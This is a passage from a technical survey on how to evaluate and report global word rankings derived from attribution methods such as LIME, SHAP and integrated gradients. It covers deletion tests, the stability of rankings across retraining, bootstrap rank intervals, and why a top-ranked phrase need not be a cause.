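This variant, which might be called list deletion, penalises rare words heavily. If the misspelling "apendicitis" occurs in one of 5,000 surgery notes, deleting it lowers the average probability by at most 0.0002, and a list of twenty such misspellings would score almost zero. Under per-document deletion, putting the same misspelling at the top of the ranking barely lowers the ranking's score, because only one note contains it and the other 4,999 lose whichever of their own words rank highest.

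### Which pooling formula does best?

Van der Linden and colleagues applied per-document deletion to LIME scores for two models. One classified 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with 85% accuracy. The other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into twenty groups, with about 75% accuracy. They deleted up to 20 words per sentence and 50 per post, and compared each ranking with the average of five random orders.

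The root of the sum did only slightly better than random on both tasks. At the start, its curve was no steeper than the random one, so the words it ranked highest affected the predictions no more than average words did. Averaging and homogeneity weighting both did clearly better. Averaging was slightly ahead on the reviews, and homogeneity weighting was ahead on the newsgroups, where a word's importance can spread over many classes.

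Mor and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with list deletion. They tested twenty-word lists on two sets of tweets and two sets of Amazon reviews, with 3,000 to 12,500 test documents in each. Averaging did worst. The root of the anchor count, homogeneity weighting and their own probability-based formula performed similarly, although the probability-based curve rose most steeply at first. The pattern held for logistic regression, BERT and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

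The two papers also used different explanation methods, but the choice of test probably explains much of their disagreement about averaging, because averaging fills the top of the list with rare words. An analyst could reasonably use averages to order the words within each document, but should not use them to publish a top-twenty list, at least without a minimum count.

Mor and colleagues also tried adding words instead of deleting them. They wrote short sentences containing top-ranked words and appended each one to every document with the opposite label. Adding "It is just a small item" to toy reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small". Across eight such sentences, accuracy fell by 32–62% with the ranked word and by 0–8% when the word was replaced or removed. This is fairly direct evidence that the model responds to those words, though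 the researchers chose the words and wrote the sentences.

### A test on 72,680 care assessments

In Germany, the Medical Service assesses how much support people need when they apply for long-term care benefits. Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, used rankings to look for the circumstances that affect these assessments, partly to find out whether the existing lists of criteria are complete. They had 72,680 applications from Berlin and Brandenburg, submitted between 2017 and 2019. Each contained written notes, an overall care grade, and a level for each of six areas of life, such as mobility and cognitive skills.

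They trained a German clinical version of BERT to predict all seven outcomes from the notes. The notes averaged about 1,500 tokens, and the model can read only 512 at a time, so they split each text into overlapping pieces and combined the results. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on sequences of one to three words. With each outcome reduced to three levels, BERT had an average F1 score of 81 and the linear classifier 76. (F1 combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its findings that are right, and 100 is perfect.)

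They built and ranked the phrases in four steps:

1. **Score.** Compute token scores with several methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. **Merge.** Add up the scores of each word's pieces, then give every sequence of up to three words the mean of its word scores, leaving out stop words.
3. **Filter.** Discard negative scores, because evidence against one outcome may be evidence for another.
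4. **Pool.** Rank the phrases for each outcome, once by average score and once with homogeneity weighting. The weighting here lowers a phrase's score if its importance is spread over several of the seven outcomes.

With integrated gradients, the top phrases by average score mostly occurred only once in the collection, such as "panic attacks" for cognitive skills. Setting a minimum count didn't solve this, because the new top phrases occurred exactly that many times. Homogeneity weighting put "patchy" first, with 6,442 occurrences, followed by "short-term memory patchy" with 3,974. These phrases are much more representative of the notes, but they overlap, as expected from the section on merging.

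One author then judged each method's top 20 phrases for each of the seven outcomes (140 per method) as correctly assigned to the outcome, wrongly assigned or irrelevant.

| Scores and pooling | Correct | Wrong | Irrelevant | Average occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, homogeneity-weighted | 87% | 1% | 13% | 3,383 |
| Relevance propagation, homogeneity-weighted | 86% | 0% | 14% | 6,067 |
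| Relevance propagation, averaged | 83% | 9% | 8% | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged | 83% | 13% | 4% | 1 |
| Linear classifier, homogeneity-weighted | 75% | 2% | 24% | 6,429 |
| Linear classifier, weights times average input | 64% | 1% | 35% | 8,801 |

The gap between 87% and 83% is only about six phrases out of 140. Homogeneity weighting had a larger effect on the type of error. With integrated gradients, it nearly eliminated wrongly assigned phrases but tripled the share of irrelevant ones.

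The removal test gave very different results. Şerbetci and colleagues applied per-document deletion to 500 test documents and measured the fall in the model's raw score for the true label. Integrated gradients with homogeneity weighting, which had the highest share of correct phrases, did about as well as a random order. For relevance propagation, homogeneity weighting did slightly better than averaging.

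### Why the two evaluations disagree

The judge and the removal test measured different things. Someone who knows the care system can see that "personal hygiene" belongs under self-sufficiency without knowing anything about the model. A list of terms copied from the assessment manual would probably have done very well with the same judge. The 87% shows that the phrases are plausible and fit their topics, but it is not evidence of faithfulness. It also comes from a single judge with a stake in the study, so it is unknown how far another person would have agreed.

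The poor removal result doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong either. The test seems to have used the overall care grade, which combines all six areas of life. Homogeneity weighting favours phrases that matter for only one outcome, so it may rank phrases lower if they affect both the overall grade and one of its components. Using the true label could also have affected the result, because when the model predicts the wrong grade, deleting the words responsible for the mistake can raise the score for the true one, which counts against the ranking.

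A separate test deleted tokens in the order of each document's own scores and tracked the F1 score for the care grade. Relevance propagation did best by a wide margin, and integrated gradients came second. Yet the human judge rated the two methods almost equally. Even after every token was deleted, F1 was about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model could use the length of the text.

Şerbetci and colleagues also looked for phrases that were important for the overall grade but not covered by any of the six areas, because such phrases would suggest a gap in the official assessment. They found none. That is evidence against a gap only if the ranking reflects what the model uses, and the removal test gives little support for that.

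### Deletion produces unnatural text

When a word is deleted, a model may react to the damaged sentence as well as to the loss of that word. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) measured the distance between altered and ordinary texts, using numerical representations of their content. The distance was 8.6 after deleting words and 4.1 after deleting whole sentences. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural input may also lead large language models to refuse a request.

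Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A test then replaces the word with a mask token. The model never saw a lone mask during training, so its output depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. If "good" scores 0.95 and the mask scores 0.50, the word appears to matter a great deal, but if another training run gives the mask 0.90, the same word appears to matter very little.

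Their solution is to train the model on incomplete texts as well, by adding a copy of every training example with 50–95% of the tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but it changed the results of removal tests considerably. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the average drop after deleting the words that one method chose as important shrank from 56 to 32 points. Much of the original drop may therefore have occurred because the model was unfamiliar with incomplete text.

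Comparisons between methods were more consistent. LIME beat integrated gradients in the deletion test on all five datasets in the main results, with both ordinary and specially trained models. The random baseline also helps, since random deletions damage the text too, but it is an imperfect control because deleting a verb probably disrupts a sentence more than deleting an article.

How words are removed also matters. For a model without special training, Hase and colleagues recommend masking tokens or making the model ignore them, because both disturbed its predictions less than deletion did. Filling the gaps with plausible words makes the text more natural, but *ICE* (2026) points out that the new words may carry some of the same information as the old ones.

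### Synonyms can hide a word's importance

Removal tests also underestimate the importance of words that have substitutes in the same document. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives the example "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." The classifier labeled it positive with a confidence of 1.0, and deleting any single word changed neither the label nor the confidence. A test that deletes one word at a time would therefore give every word in the sentence an importance of zero.

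Deleting several words in sequence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a model that takes four words. The model adds 0.7 if at least one of the first two words is present, and 0.3 if at least one of the other two is. Even with the best order of deletion, the total drop in output after each deletion is 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which averages 0.6. If the model instead requires both words in each pair, the best order gives 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.925. So a perfect ranking gets a much lower score when words can replace each other.

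In a care report of 1,500 tokens, "forgetful", "disoriented" and "dementia" may all support the same prediction. A global ranking might put "dementia" near the top and "forgetful" several hundred places lower, so the test would delete "dementia" and leave "forgetful". This could partly explain the near-random result in the German study, though nobody has tested it there.

The interaction between two words, introduced earlier, can reveal such cases. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) planted pairs of interchangeable invented words in training data, so that either word was enough to determine the label. Its test flagged a pair if the interaction was negative and at least half as large as the smaller of the two words' separate effects. The test flagged every interchangeable pair, but also 35–38% of the test items in which one word alone determined the label, so it is better for ruling out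 substitutes than for proving they exist.

The best possible score also differs between models. On the same short restaurant and business reviews, Edin and colleagues found that it averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for one and poor for the other. They suggest rescaling each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion can achieve:

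$$\text{normalised AOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}$$

Checking every order is impossible for long texts, so they search only the most promising ones, which still takes about ten minutes for a 512-token text. The rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods within one model. Comparing pooling formulas on a single model, as van der Linden and colleagues and Mor and colleagues did, is therefore safer than comparing AOPC scores between models.

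### What a single average hides

A ranking that does well in a removal test can still describe some documents badly, as the average score for "shuttle" did in the previous section.

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem with tabular data instead of text. One model used census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average absolute SHAP score, at 0.73, but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average of 0.43 but were in the top three for 34%. A few people with very large capital gains had pulled up the average for that feature.

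They compared four ways to rank the features:

| Summary | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|
| Average absolute score | A large effect on average |
| Range from lowest to highest score | A large effect on at least a few cases |
| Range from the 5th to the 95th percentile | A large effect on a sizeable group |
| Share of cases with the feature in the top three | A leading role in many predictions |

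Capital losses, for example, ranked eighth by average but second by full range, because of a few extreme values.

In preliminary interviews, all ten developers said they used rankings by average score. Seven then took part in the main study, where they saw the usual ranking first and all four later. Most first described the model in terms of a few top features, but became less certain after seeing the other rankings. One said the comparison had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Another used the rankings to find implausible blood pressure values in a health dataset.

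The participants also worried that comparing four rankings would take too long. The study had only seven participants, in sessions of about an hour, so it can't show how common these reactions are or whether greater uncertainty leads to better decisions. But the extra summaries need no further model runs and would be easy to add to a list of phrases. For text, it would make sense to calculate them only over documents that contain the phrase, since most phrases are absent from most documents.

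### Separate rankings for different kinds of text

Another option is to pool scores within groups of similar texts. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, did this for a model that detects chatbots posing as customers. They grouped pieces of text by dialogue act (what the speaker is doing, such as stating a preference for a hotel's location) and made a separate ranking for each act. To explain a new message, they combined the rankings for the acts it contained.

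When customers stated their travel needs, phrases such as "any recommendations?" pointed towards a chatbot, while "my wife" pointed towards a human. A single ranking of phrases for the whole collection was less specific to the message.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches with list deletion, using up to twenty words. They used conversations about hotels and travel, and pooled scores with either the formula from Mor and colleagues or the log-odds ratio from Monroe and colleagues. The rankings by dialogue act had higher AOPC scores for both datasets, classes and formulas, and all the differences were statistically significant.

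This advantage probably comes partly from coverage. A message about hotel prices is more likely to contain words from a list about hotel prices than from a general list, and under list deletion a message with no listed words contributes nothing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scores were lower for messages classified as human because those messages shared fewer words with the lists. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a similar problem with features inside a language model. Features that rank high globally are often inactive in a particular sentence, so switching them off has no effect on that sentence.

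A fairer comparison would delete the same number of words from each message under both rankings. If the rankings by dialogue act still did better, their top words would be more influential, not just more likely to occur. The same comparison could show whether clinical notes need separate rankings for admission notes, discharge summaries and scan reports.

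## Would another training run, model or explanation method give the same ranking?

A ranking comes from one training run, one type of model and one explanation method, and each could easily have been different. Training is partly random. A number called the seed fixes the order of the examples and some of the starting weights, and a random split decides which documents the model learns from. The analyst picks the type of model and the explanation method.

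How much a ranking's stability matters depends on the claim it supports. A hospital that wants to know how its installed classifier works needs a ranking for that classifier only, even if a retrained version would use other words. A ranking used to support a claim about the corpus or domain should stay about the same after retraining. If the top phrases change with every random seed, they probably reflect the training run more than the notes.

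### The same model with a different seed

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the models' outputs on two short news passages. The correlation between explanations from different seeds was 0.15 for one passage and 0.39 for the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations. Comparing only models with nearly equal accuracy hardly raised the correlations.

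In one news article, two models focused on punctuation and conjunctions, while a third focused on nouns such as "parties" and "government". A logistic regression on 19 linguistic features gave the same explanation every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

Other studies found effects of different sizes. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reported that 40–60% of the most important units differed between seeds for older kinds of network. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found only a limited effect for BERT, which was larger in longer sentences.

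Some of this variation seems to come from the task. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) used a very simple task in which each ten-word sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the class. Explanations from different seeds were almost identical. When random words replaced "James", only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Each explanation for that class then had a correlation of only about 0.7 with the average of the others, because the texts contained no distinctive word to highlight. A list for "no surgery" might be less stable than one for "surgery" for the same reason.

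### One hundred retrainings on web texts

Those studies compared explanations of single texts. Pooling should average away some of the noise, and Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, measured how much remains. They used 38,760 English web texts in eight classes, such as how-to pages, lyrics and opinion. Their method, SACX, works as follows:

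1. **Split.** Shuffle the texts and set about a third aside.
2. **Train and explain.** Train XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on the rest. Run integrated gradients on the texts from the other third that it classifies correctly.
3. **Pool.** Keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each text and average each word's scores by class.
4. **Repeat.** Do this 100 times with new splits and new starting weights for the final layer.
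5. **Filter.** Keep only words with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and drop words that occur in fewer than five texts.

Selection frequency is the share of runs in which a word gets through step 3:

$$\mathrm{SF}(w)=\frac{\text{number of runs that select } w}{\text{number of runs}}$$

Before filtering, the top ten words for informational descriptions were "lollies", "verdant", "especially", "endorsing", "forebears", "equations", "gerald", "colin", "indy" and "exaggerating". "Colin" came from three runs and each of the others from one. The first word to pass the filter was "abstract", which ranked 45th and had a selection frequency of 98%. To collect 100 stable words per class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average, and to rank 67,859 for the worst class. No word passed for spoken language, which had only 470 texts and very erratic accuracy.

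Training randomness is only part of the reason. Averaging can also put a word with a single high score at the top, as with the misspelling "apendicitis" earlier. "Especially" is common and must have occurred in many of the explained texts in every run, yet it reached the top 20 in only one run. A formula that rewards frequent selection would not have put it first, so the figure of 22,940 reflects the pooling formula as well as the model's instability.

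The filtered lists make much more sense. They include "recipe", "ingredients" and "preheat" for how-to pages, and "question", "answer" and "forum" for discussions.

### What the filter discards

The filter removes words that rank highly by chance, but also rare words that the model treats consistently. Suppose the model correctly classifies 60% of a class's texts. Each text then has about a 0.2 chance of contributing to a run, because it must also be in the third of the data that is set aside. If a word occurs in k of these texts and reaches the top 20 whenever at least one of them contributes, its expected selection frequency is 1 − 0.8ᵏ. This is 67% for five texts and 74% for six, so a word in five texts would usually fail the filter even if every model treated it identically.

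A cutoff on selection frequency can also remove words that can replace each other. If half the models rely on "appendectomy" and the other half on "appendix", each word has a selection frequency of about 50%, and a higher cutoff removes both, although every model used one of them. Grouping such words before counting would keep them.

Rönnqvist and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the same splits. Its top 100 words had a mean selection frequency of 92%, compared with 74% for XLM-R, and its F1 score was slightly lower (65% against 68%). Some of the gap in selection frequency probably comes from settings that favoured the linear model. It could select 1,000 words per class in each run, it ignored very rare words from the start, and its filter was set at 0.6.

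A list that passes the filter can still change when the settings change. In an earlier version of the study, Rönnqvist and colleagues used the same texts, model and explanation method with somewhat different settings. The two versions share 13 of the top 15 words for discussions, but only four for lyrics: "lyrics", "poem", "truth" and "finally".

### Why related words swap places

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. Any ranking that orders the two must then either change between training runs or be wrong for some of the models.

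Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Most of their evidence comes from tabular data, but text contains many near-duplicate terms, such as "appendix" and "appendectomy".

Their solution is to average the scores over at least 25 models and to report ties. For two features j and k and M models, the test statistic is the average difference in score divided by its standard error:

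$$Z_{jk}=\frac{\bar\Delta_{jk}}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt{M}}$$

Suppose "appendix" scores 0.02 higher than "appendectomy" on average over 25 models, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 across models. Then Z is 1, well below the usual threshold of 1.96, and the list should show the two words as tied. If the average difference were 0.08, Z would be 4 and the order would be reliable.

### Another type of model

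Using a different type of model can change the ranking even when the predictions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP scores from pairs of models that made the same predictions on 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. A tree-based and a linear model agreed much less than two tree-based models did, because tree-based models can represent interactions between features and linear models can't.

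*Assessing the Performance of AI Models in Misinformation Detection* (2026) compares the 15 words that LIME ranked highest for each of four classifiers that sort tweets about Ukraine into six categories. It measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of words in both lists divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The index averaged 0.46, so two lists shared about nine of their 15 words on average. Overlap was highest for the politics category (0.69) and lowest for conflict (0.28).

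These figures may overstate the agreement to expect on other tasks, because all four models learned from labels tied to lists of keywords. The keywords themselves received only 10–17% of the LIME weight, but words that often accompany them would also tend to appear on every model's list. Agreement was lower among the four Swedish classifiers discussed in the section on expert review, with rank correlations of only 0.22 to 0.34 under integrated gradients.

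### Four explainers on one classifier

Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, kept the model fixed and changed only the explanation method. Their model, a version of BERT for biomedical text, classifies medical studies as methodologically rigorous or not. They explained its predictions for 200 studies, deliberately including many uncertain predictions, and obtained 80,901 token scores per method.

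Two of the explainers were integrated gradients and SHAP's PartitionExplainer. The other two used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024. GPT-4o masked each token in turn, chose further combinations to mask over ten rounds, received the resulting changes in the classifier's output, and then scored every token. One version received the tokens and the criteria for rigour, and the other received only the tokens' positions.

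Zhou and colleagues ran a removal test that masked positively and negatively scored tokens separately. The correlations in the table are with SHAP's scores.

| Explainer | Removal test (95% interval) | Correlation with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 (0.200 to 0.244) | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 (0.202 to 0.247) | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 (0.012 to 0.038) | −0.031 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens | 0.029 (0.014 to 0.043) | 0.004 |

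SHAP and integrated gradients did equally well on the removal test but agreed only moderately on how to rank tokens. Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.19, so they put about 60% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A good removal score therefore doesn't show that a ranking is the only correct one.

Integrated gradients was better at finding tokens that raised the predicted probability of rigour, and SHAP was better at finding tokens that lowered it. The baseline may have contributed to this difference. Zhou and colleagues used padding tokens, for which the classifier gave an 11.7% probability of rigour, although 41.5% of the sampled studies were rigorous. They warn that such a low baseline may inflate the scores of positive tokens.

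The GPT-4o scores were much worse. Both versions scored "pilot" as evidence of rigour, contrary to the other two methods and to the criteria that human reviewers used. Masking the tokens that GPT-4o scored as negative lowered the probability of rigour when it should have raised it. Reversing all the signs made the overall result worse, so a simple sign error doesn't explain the failure. The experiment covers one older model with two sets of prompts, and newer models might do better.

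The pooled lists of SHAP and integrated gradients looked more alike than their token scores. Both gave prominence to terms for study design, such as "cohort", "pilot", "randomly" and "blind", once a minimum count was in place. The choice of minimum had a large effect on what could appear:

| Minimum occurrences | Distinct tokens left | Top tokens for SHAP and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,369 | study design, years and topics |
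| 10 | 1,073 | mostly study design |
| 100 | 87 | mostly study design |

A minimum of 100 removes almost 99% of the distinct tokens before the ranking starts. Two methods will then tend to produce similar lists partly because so few candidates remain.

Smaller comparisons also find partial agreement. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared the top 20 tokens from five explanation methods. The average Jaccard index ranged from 0.17 for a vague category of general conditions to 0.34 for tumours, which corresponds to roughly six to ten shared tokens. They conclude that methods agree more when the model is more accurate, but they explained only one abstract per category, so the differences could come from the particular texts.

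*PLEX* (2025) introduces a faster explanation method and reports that it chose the same top word as LIME nearly 80% of the time in a test on emotions. For the top three words, the overlap was about 50%. *φ-Table* (2025) compares six global rankings, all based on Shapley values, and finds that they can select noticeably different top-five features.

### How to report a range of ranks

A published list usually gives each phrase a single rank, which hides all this variation. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, estimates the variation by drawing new samples from the existing data with replacement. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposes a version for comparing the performance of language models that resamples seeds and test examples together. The same idea works for pooled scores:

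1. **Train.** Train, say, 25 models with different seeds and data splits, and keep one set of documents out of all of them.
2. **Score.** Explain every document in that set with every model.
3. **Resample.** Draw 25 models and the original number of documents, both with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
4. **Rank.** Repeat the whole pooling recipe on this sample, including any minimum count.
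5. **Report.** After 1,000 or more draws, give the range that contains the middle 95% of each phrase's ranks.

In each draw, the rank of word w is one plus the number of words that score at least as high:

$$r^*_w = 1+\sum_{v\neq w}\mathbf{1}\big[s^*_v \ge s^*_w\big]$$

The analyst should sample whole documents rather than single tokens, because tokens from the same document are not independent evidence. The 80,901 tokens in Zhou and colleagues' study come from only 200 documents.

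Ignoring the variation between retrainings can make a ranking look far too certain. Suppose a word occurs in 200 notes, and its score has a standard deviation of 0.20 from note to note. The standard error of its average is 0.20/√200 = 0.014, which gives an interval of about ±0.03. If retraining shifts the average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error for one model is √(0.014² + 0.05²) = 0.052, and the interval is ±0.10. More notes would barely narrow it. Averaging over 25 models would narrow it to about ±0.03, with both kinds of variation included.

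Here is what an analyst might report for the surgery classifier, with invented numbers.

| Word | Average score | Rank | 95% range of ranks | Share of draws in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apendicitis | 0.90 | 1 | 1 to absent | 63% |
| haemorrhage | 0.30 | 2 | 1–4 | 100% |
| perforation | 0.26 | 3 | 2–6 | 99% |
| drain | 0.15 | 9 | 5–31 | 62% |

The misspelling occurs in one note. A bootstrap sample leaves out any given note about 37% of the time, so the misspelling is missing from about 37% of the rankings, which shows that its rank has weak support.

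Two words can have a reliable order even when their score intervals overlap. "Haemorrhage" might score between 0.24 and 0.36 and "perforation" between 0.20 and 0.32. If both words score higher in some models than in others, "haemorrhage" could still score higher than "perforation" in 99% of the draws. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) makes the same point about a different kind of uncertainty and recommends comparing two features under the same conditions. It also suggests reporting groups, because two words may both rank reliably above a third even if their own order is unclear.

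A 95% range for each word's rank doesn't give 95% confidence that all the ranges are right at once. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) describes a stricter method, which uses joint confidence intervals for the differences between pairs. For example, if 3 words in a list of 1,000 are reliably above a given word and 980 are reliably below it, its rank lies between 4 and 20.

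*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) showed that the bootstrap handles near-ties poorly. Suppose two words are equally important, but one happens to lead by one standard error. In fresh data, each would come first half the time. The bootstrap resamples data that already contain the chance lead, so it puts the same word first in about 84% of the draws.

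As a remedy, Hall and Miller propose drawing smaller samples, which makes small leads harder to distinguish from noise. With 400 notes in each draw instead of 10,000, the same word would come first in only about 58% of draws. But a word that occurs in 200 of the 10,000 notes would appear in only about eight notes per draw, so this remedy works better for common words than for rare ones.

### Stable for the wrong reason

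A ranking that changes with every random seed is weak support for a claim about the documents, but a stable ranking can still be misleading. A list of the most common words in a corpus would be stable without reflecting any model. Models can also all learn the same shortcut if it appears in every training set.

Some words in the filtered lists from the web texts probably reflect where the texts came from. "Lyricsmode", the name of a lyrics website, had a selection frequency of 91% for lyrics. "Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "Thursday" were among the top 15 words for opinion, with frequencies of 97–98%, perhaps because blog posts include dates. All 100 splits came from the same collection, so further retraining would only have selected these words again. Testing the model on lyrics from a different website would better show whether it can recognize a song without "lyricsmode".

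## Why can a top-ranked phrase fail to be a cause?

In most of the 100 training runs, the classifier used "Lyricsmode" as evidence that a text was lyrics, but adding the website's name to a recipe would not make it lyrics. Mistaking a predictive phrase for a cause is harder to notice when the phrase is medical. If "transferred from clinic" ranks first for the surgery classifier in every run, a hospital might conclude that clinic transfers lead to operations. That is a domain claim, and the ranking is at best evidence for a model claim.

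### The steps from a ranking to the world

1. **Ranking to model.** The phrase ranks high, so the classifier uses it.
2. **Model to corpus.** The classifier uses the phrase, so surgery is more common among the notes that contain it.
3. **Corpus to domain.** Surgery is more common among those notes, so a transfer from a clinic makes surgery more likely.

The first step can fail even when several explanation methods agree. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared rankings of a language model's internal features with the measured effects of intervening on those features. The rankings from integrated gradients, SHAP and a third method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but all three matched the measured effects poorly. The experiment covered only one model, one layer and one task.

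The second step can fail because a model may respond to a word more strongly than the word's own association with the label justifies. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) traces this to the embeddings. During training, the model can place an irrelevant word close to informative ones and then treat it similarly. The step is also weak when a model predicts poorly, since the words that drive wrong predictions may have no association with the label.

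The third step involves a change of subject, because the word "haemorrhage" does not cause an operation, though the bleeding may. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain why attribution scores can still be causal in a narrower sense. The inputs of a model do cause its output, and the effect of setting some inputs T to chosen values is

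$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T,X_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

The "do" means that someone fixes these inputs, whatever they would otherwise have been, while the rest keep their usual joint distribution. Anyone with the model and some typical documents can calculate the right-hand side without knowing anything about medicine. But Janzing and colleagues stress that Y is the model's output, not a property of the outside world, and that in the world the predicted condition may even cause the features.

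Sarpong and Commey list three misreadings that they say have appeared in published applied papers. One is "Feature i is more important than feature j for the underlying phenomenon." No standard attribution method supports this claim without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose.

### A form heading that predicts but has no effect

Suppose a drug regulator has 2,000 reports of side effects, half from consumers and half from health professionals, and trains a classifier to find the serious ones. One heading appears on most consumer forms but few professional ones.

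| Serious reports | With the heading | Without the heading |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 180 of 900 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Professionals | 60 of 100 (60%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| All | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) |

Reports with the heading are much less likely to be serious overall, but the heading makes no difference among reports from the same type of reporter. The type of reporter is a confounder, because it affects both which form people fill in and how serious the events they report tend to be.

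If the classifier sees only the heading, its best outputs are 0.24 and 0.56. Adding the heading to a report then lowers the output by 32 percentage points, so the model claim is true and even causal. The corpus claim is true as well. To check the domain claim, the analyst can average over the two groups in their overall proportions:

$$P(\text{serious}\mid do(\text{heading}))=0.5\times 0.20+0.5\times 0.60=0.40$$

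The calculation without the heading also gives 0.40, so the heading's effect is zero. This is correct only if reporter type is the only confounder, which is true here by construction but, with real data, would need an argument.

A change in the forms would expose the problem. If the regulator added the heading to 90% of the professional forms, the classifier would give 900 of every 1,000 professional reports a probability of 0.24, although 60% of them are serious. More data without such a change would not expose it, because the gap between 24% and 56% is already more than 14 standard errors wide, and every retrained model would reproduce that gap.

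A real classifier takes the whole report as input and might identify professionals by their vocabulary, so the heading would get only part of the credit. The rest would go to medical terms, which look much more like causes than a heading does.

### Other ways the inference fails

A phrase can rank highly because it restates the label, a problem called label leakage. In *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort 1,121 children's hospital records into four diagnoses, one of which was wheeze. They replaced the names of the diagnoses with a neutral placeholder. A SHAP ranking then gave unusually high scores to the respiratory examination field, which contained phrases such as "wheeze present", so they removed the whole field. Several top phrases in the speech-delay study, such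 as "speech delay", come close to restating the label.

*Label leakage unmasked* examines total leakage in autism screening models. Their inputs include the answers to a questionnaire whose score defines the label, so the models only reconstruct the scoring rule.

**The phrase may record a treatment or consequence of the outcome.** "Started antibiotics" may predict sepsis very well because doctors give antibiotics to patients they believe have it. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* uses this example, and notes that information about the outcome can also leak in through the way analysts choose the records. If the records of sepsis patients stop when sepsis begins but all other records run to discharge, words about coming off a ventilator will count as evidence against sepsis.

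Notes written near death are an extreme case. *From Sentiment to Signal* points out that language about comfort-focused care or family meetings results from a decision doctors have already made. It recommends repeating the analysis without the final 24 and 48 hours of each admission, but warns that this also discards a period likely to contain useful warning signs.

When a label records a human decision, a top-ranked phrase may reflect how people assign the label rather than what causes the condition. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* reports that in one widely used collection of intensive-care records, trained staff choose the diagnosis codes after reading the signed notes. A phrase may therefore predict a code because it prompts the coder to choose that code. In the German study of care assessments, the label was a grade given by an assessor. A phrase that raises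 the predicted grade could reflect the assessors' habits, so calling it a risk factor for needing care would overstate the evidence.

**Correlated words can share credit.** A word that the model ignores can still get a score if the software fills in missing words based on the remaining ones, as with "appendix" and "appendectomy" earlier. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two inputs are always equal and the model returns the first and ignores the second, yet each gets half the credit.

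A low-ranked phrase can still describe a cause. Filling in missing words independently gives a zero to any word the model ignores, which describes the model correctly but can hide causes in the world. Suppose that falls cause fractures and fractures lead to surgery. A classifier that predicts surgery from the word "fracture" may ignore "fall", which then scores zero even though falls do lead to surgery. *Shapley Flow* (2020) describes this problem and proposes a method that credits both direct and indirect effects, but the analyst has to supply the causal relationships between the inputs.

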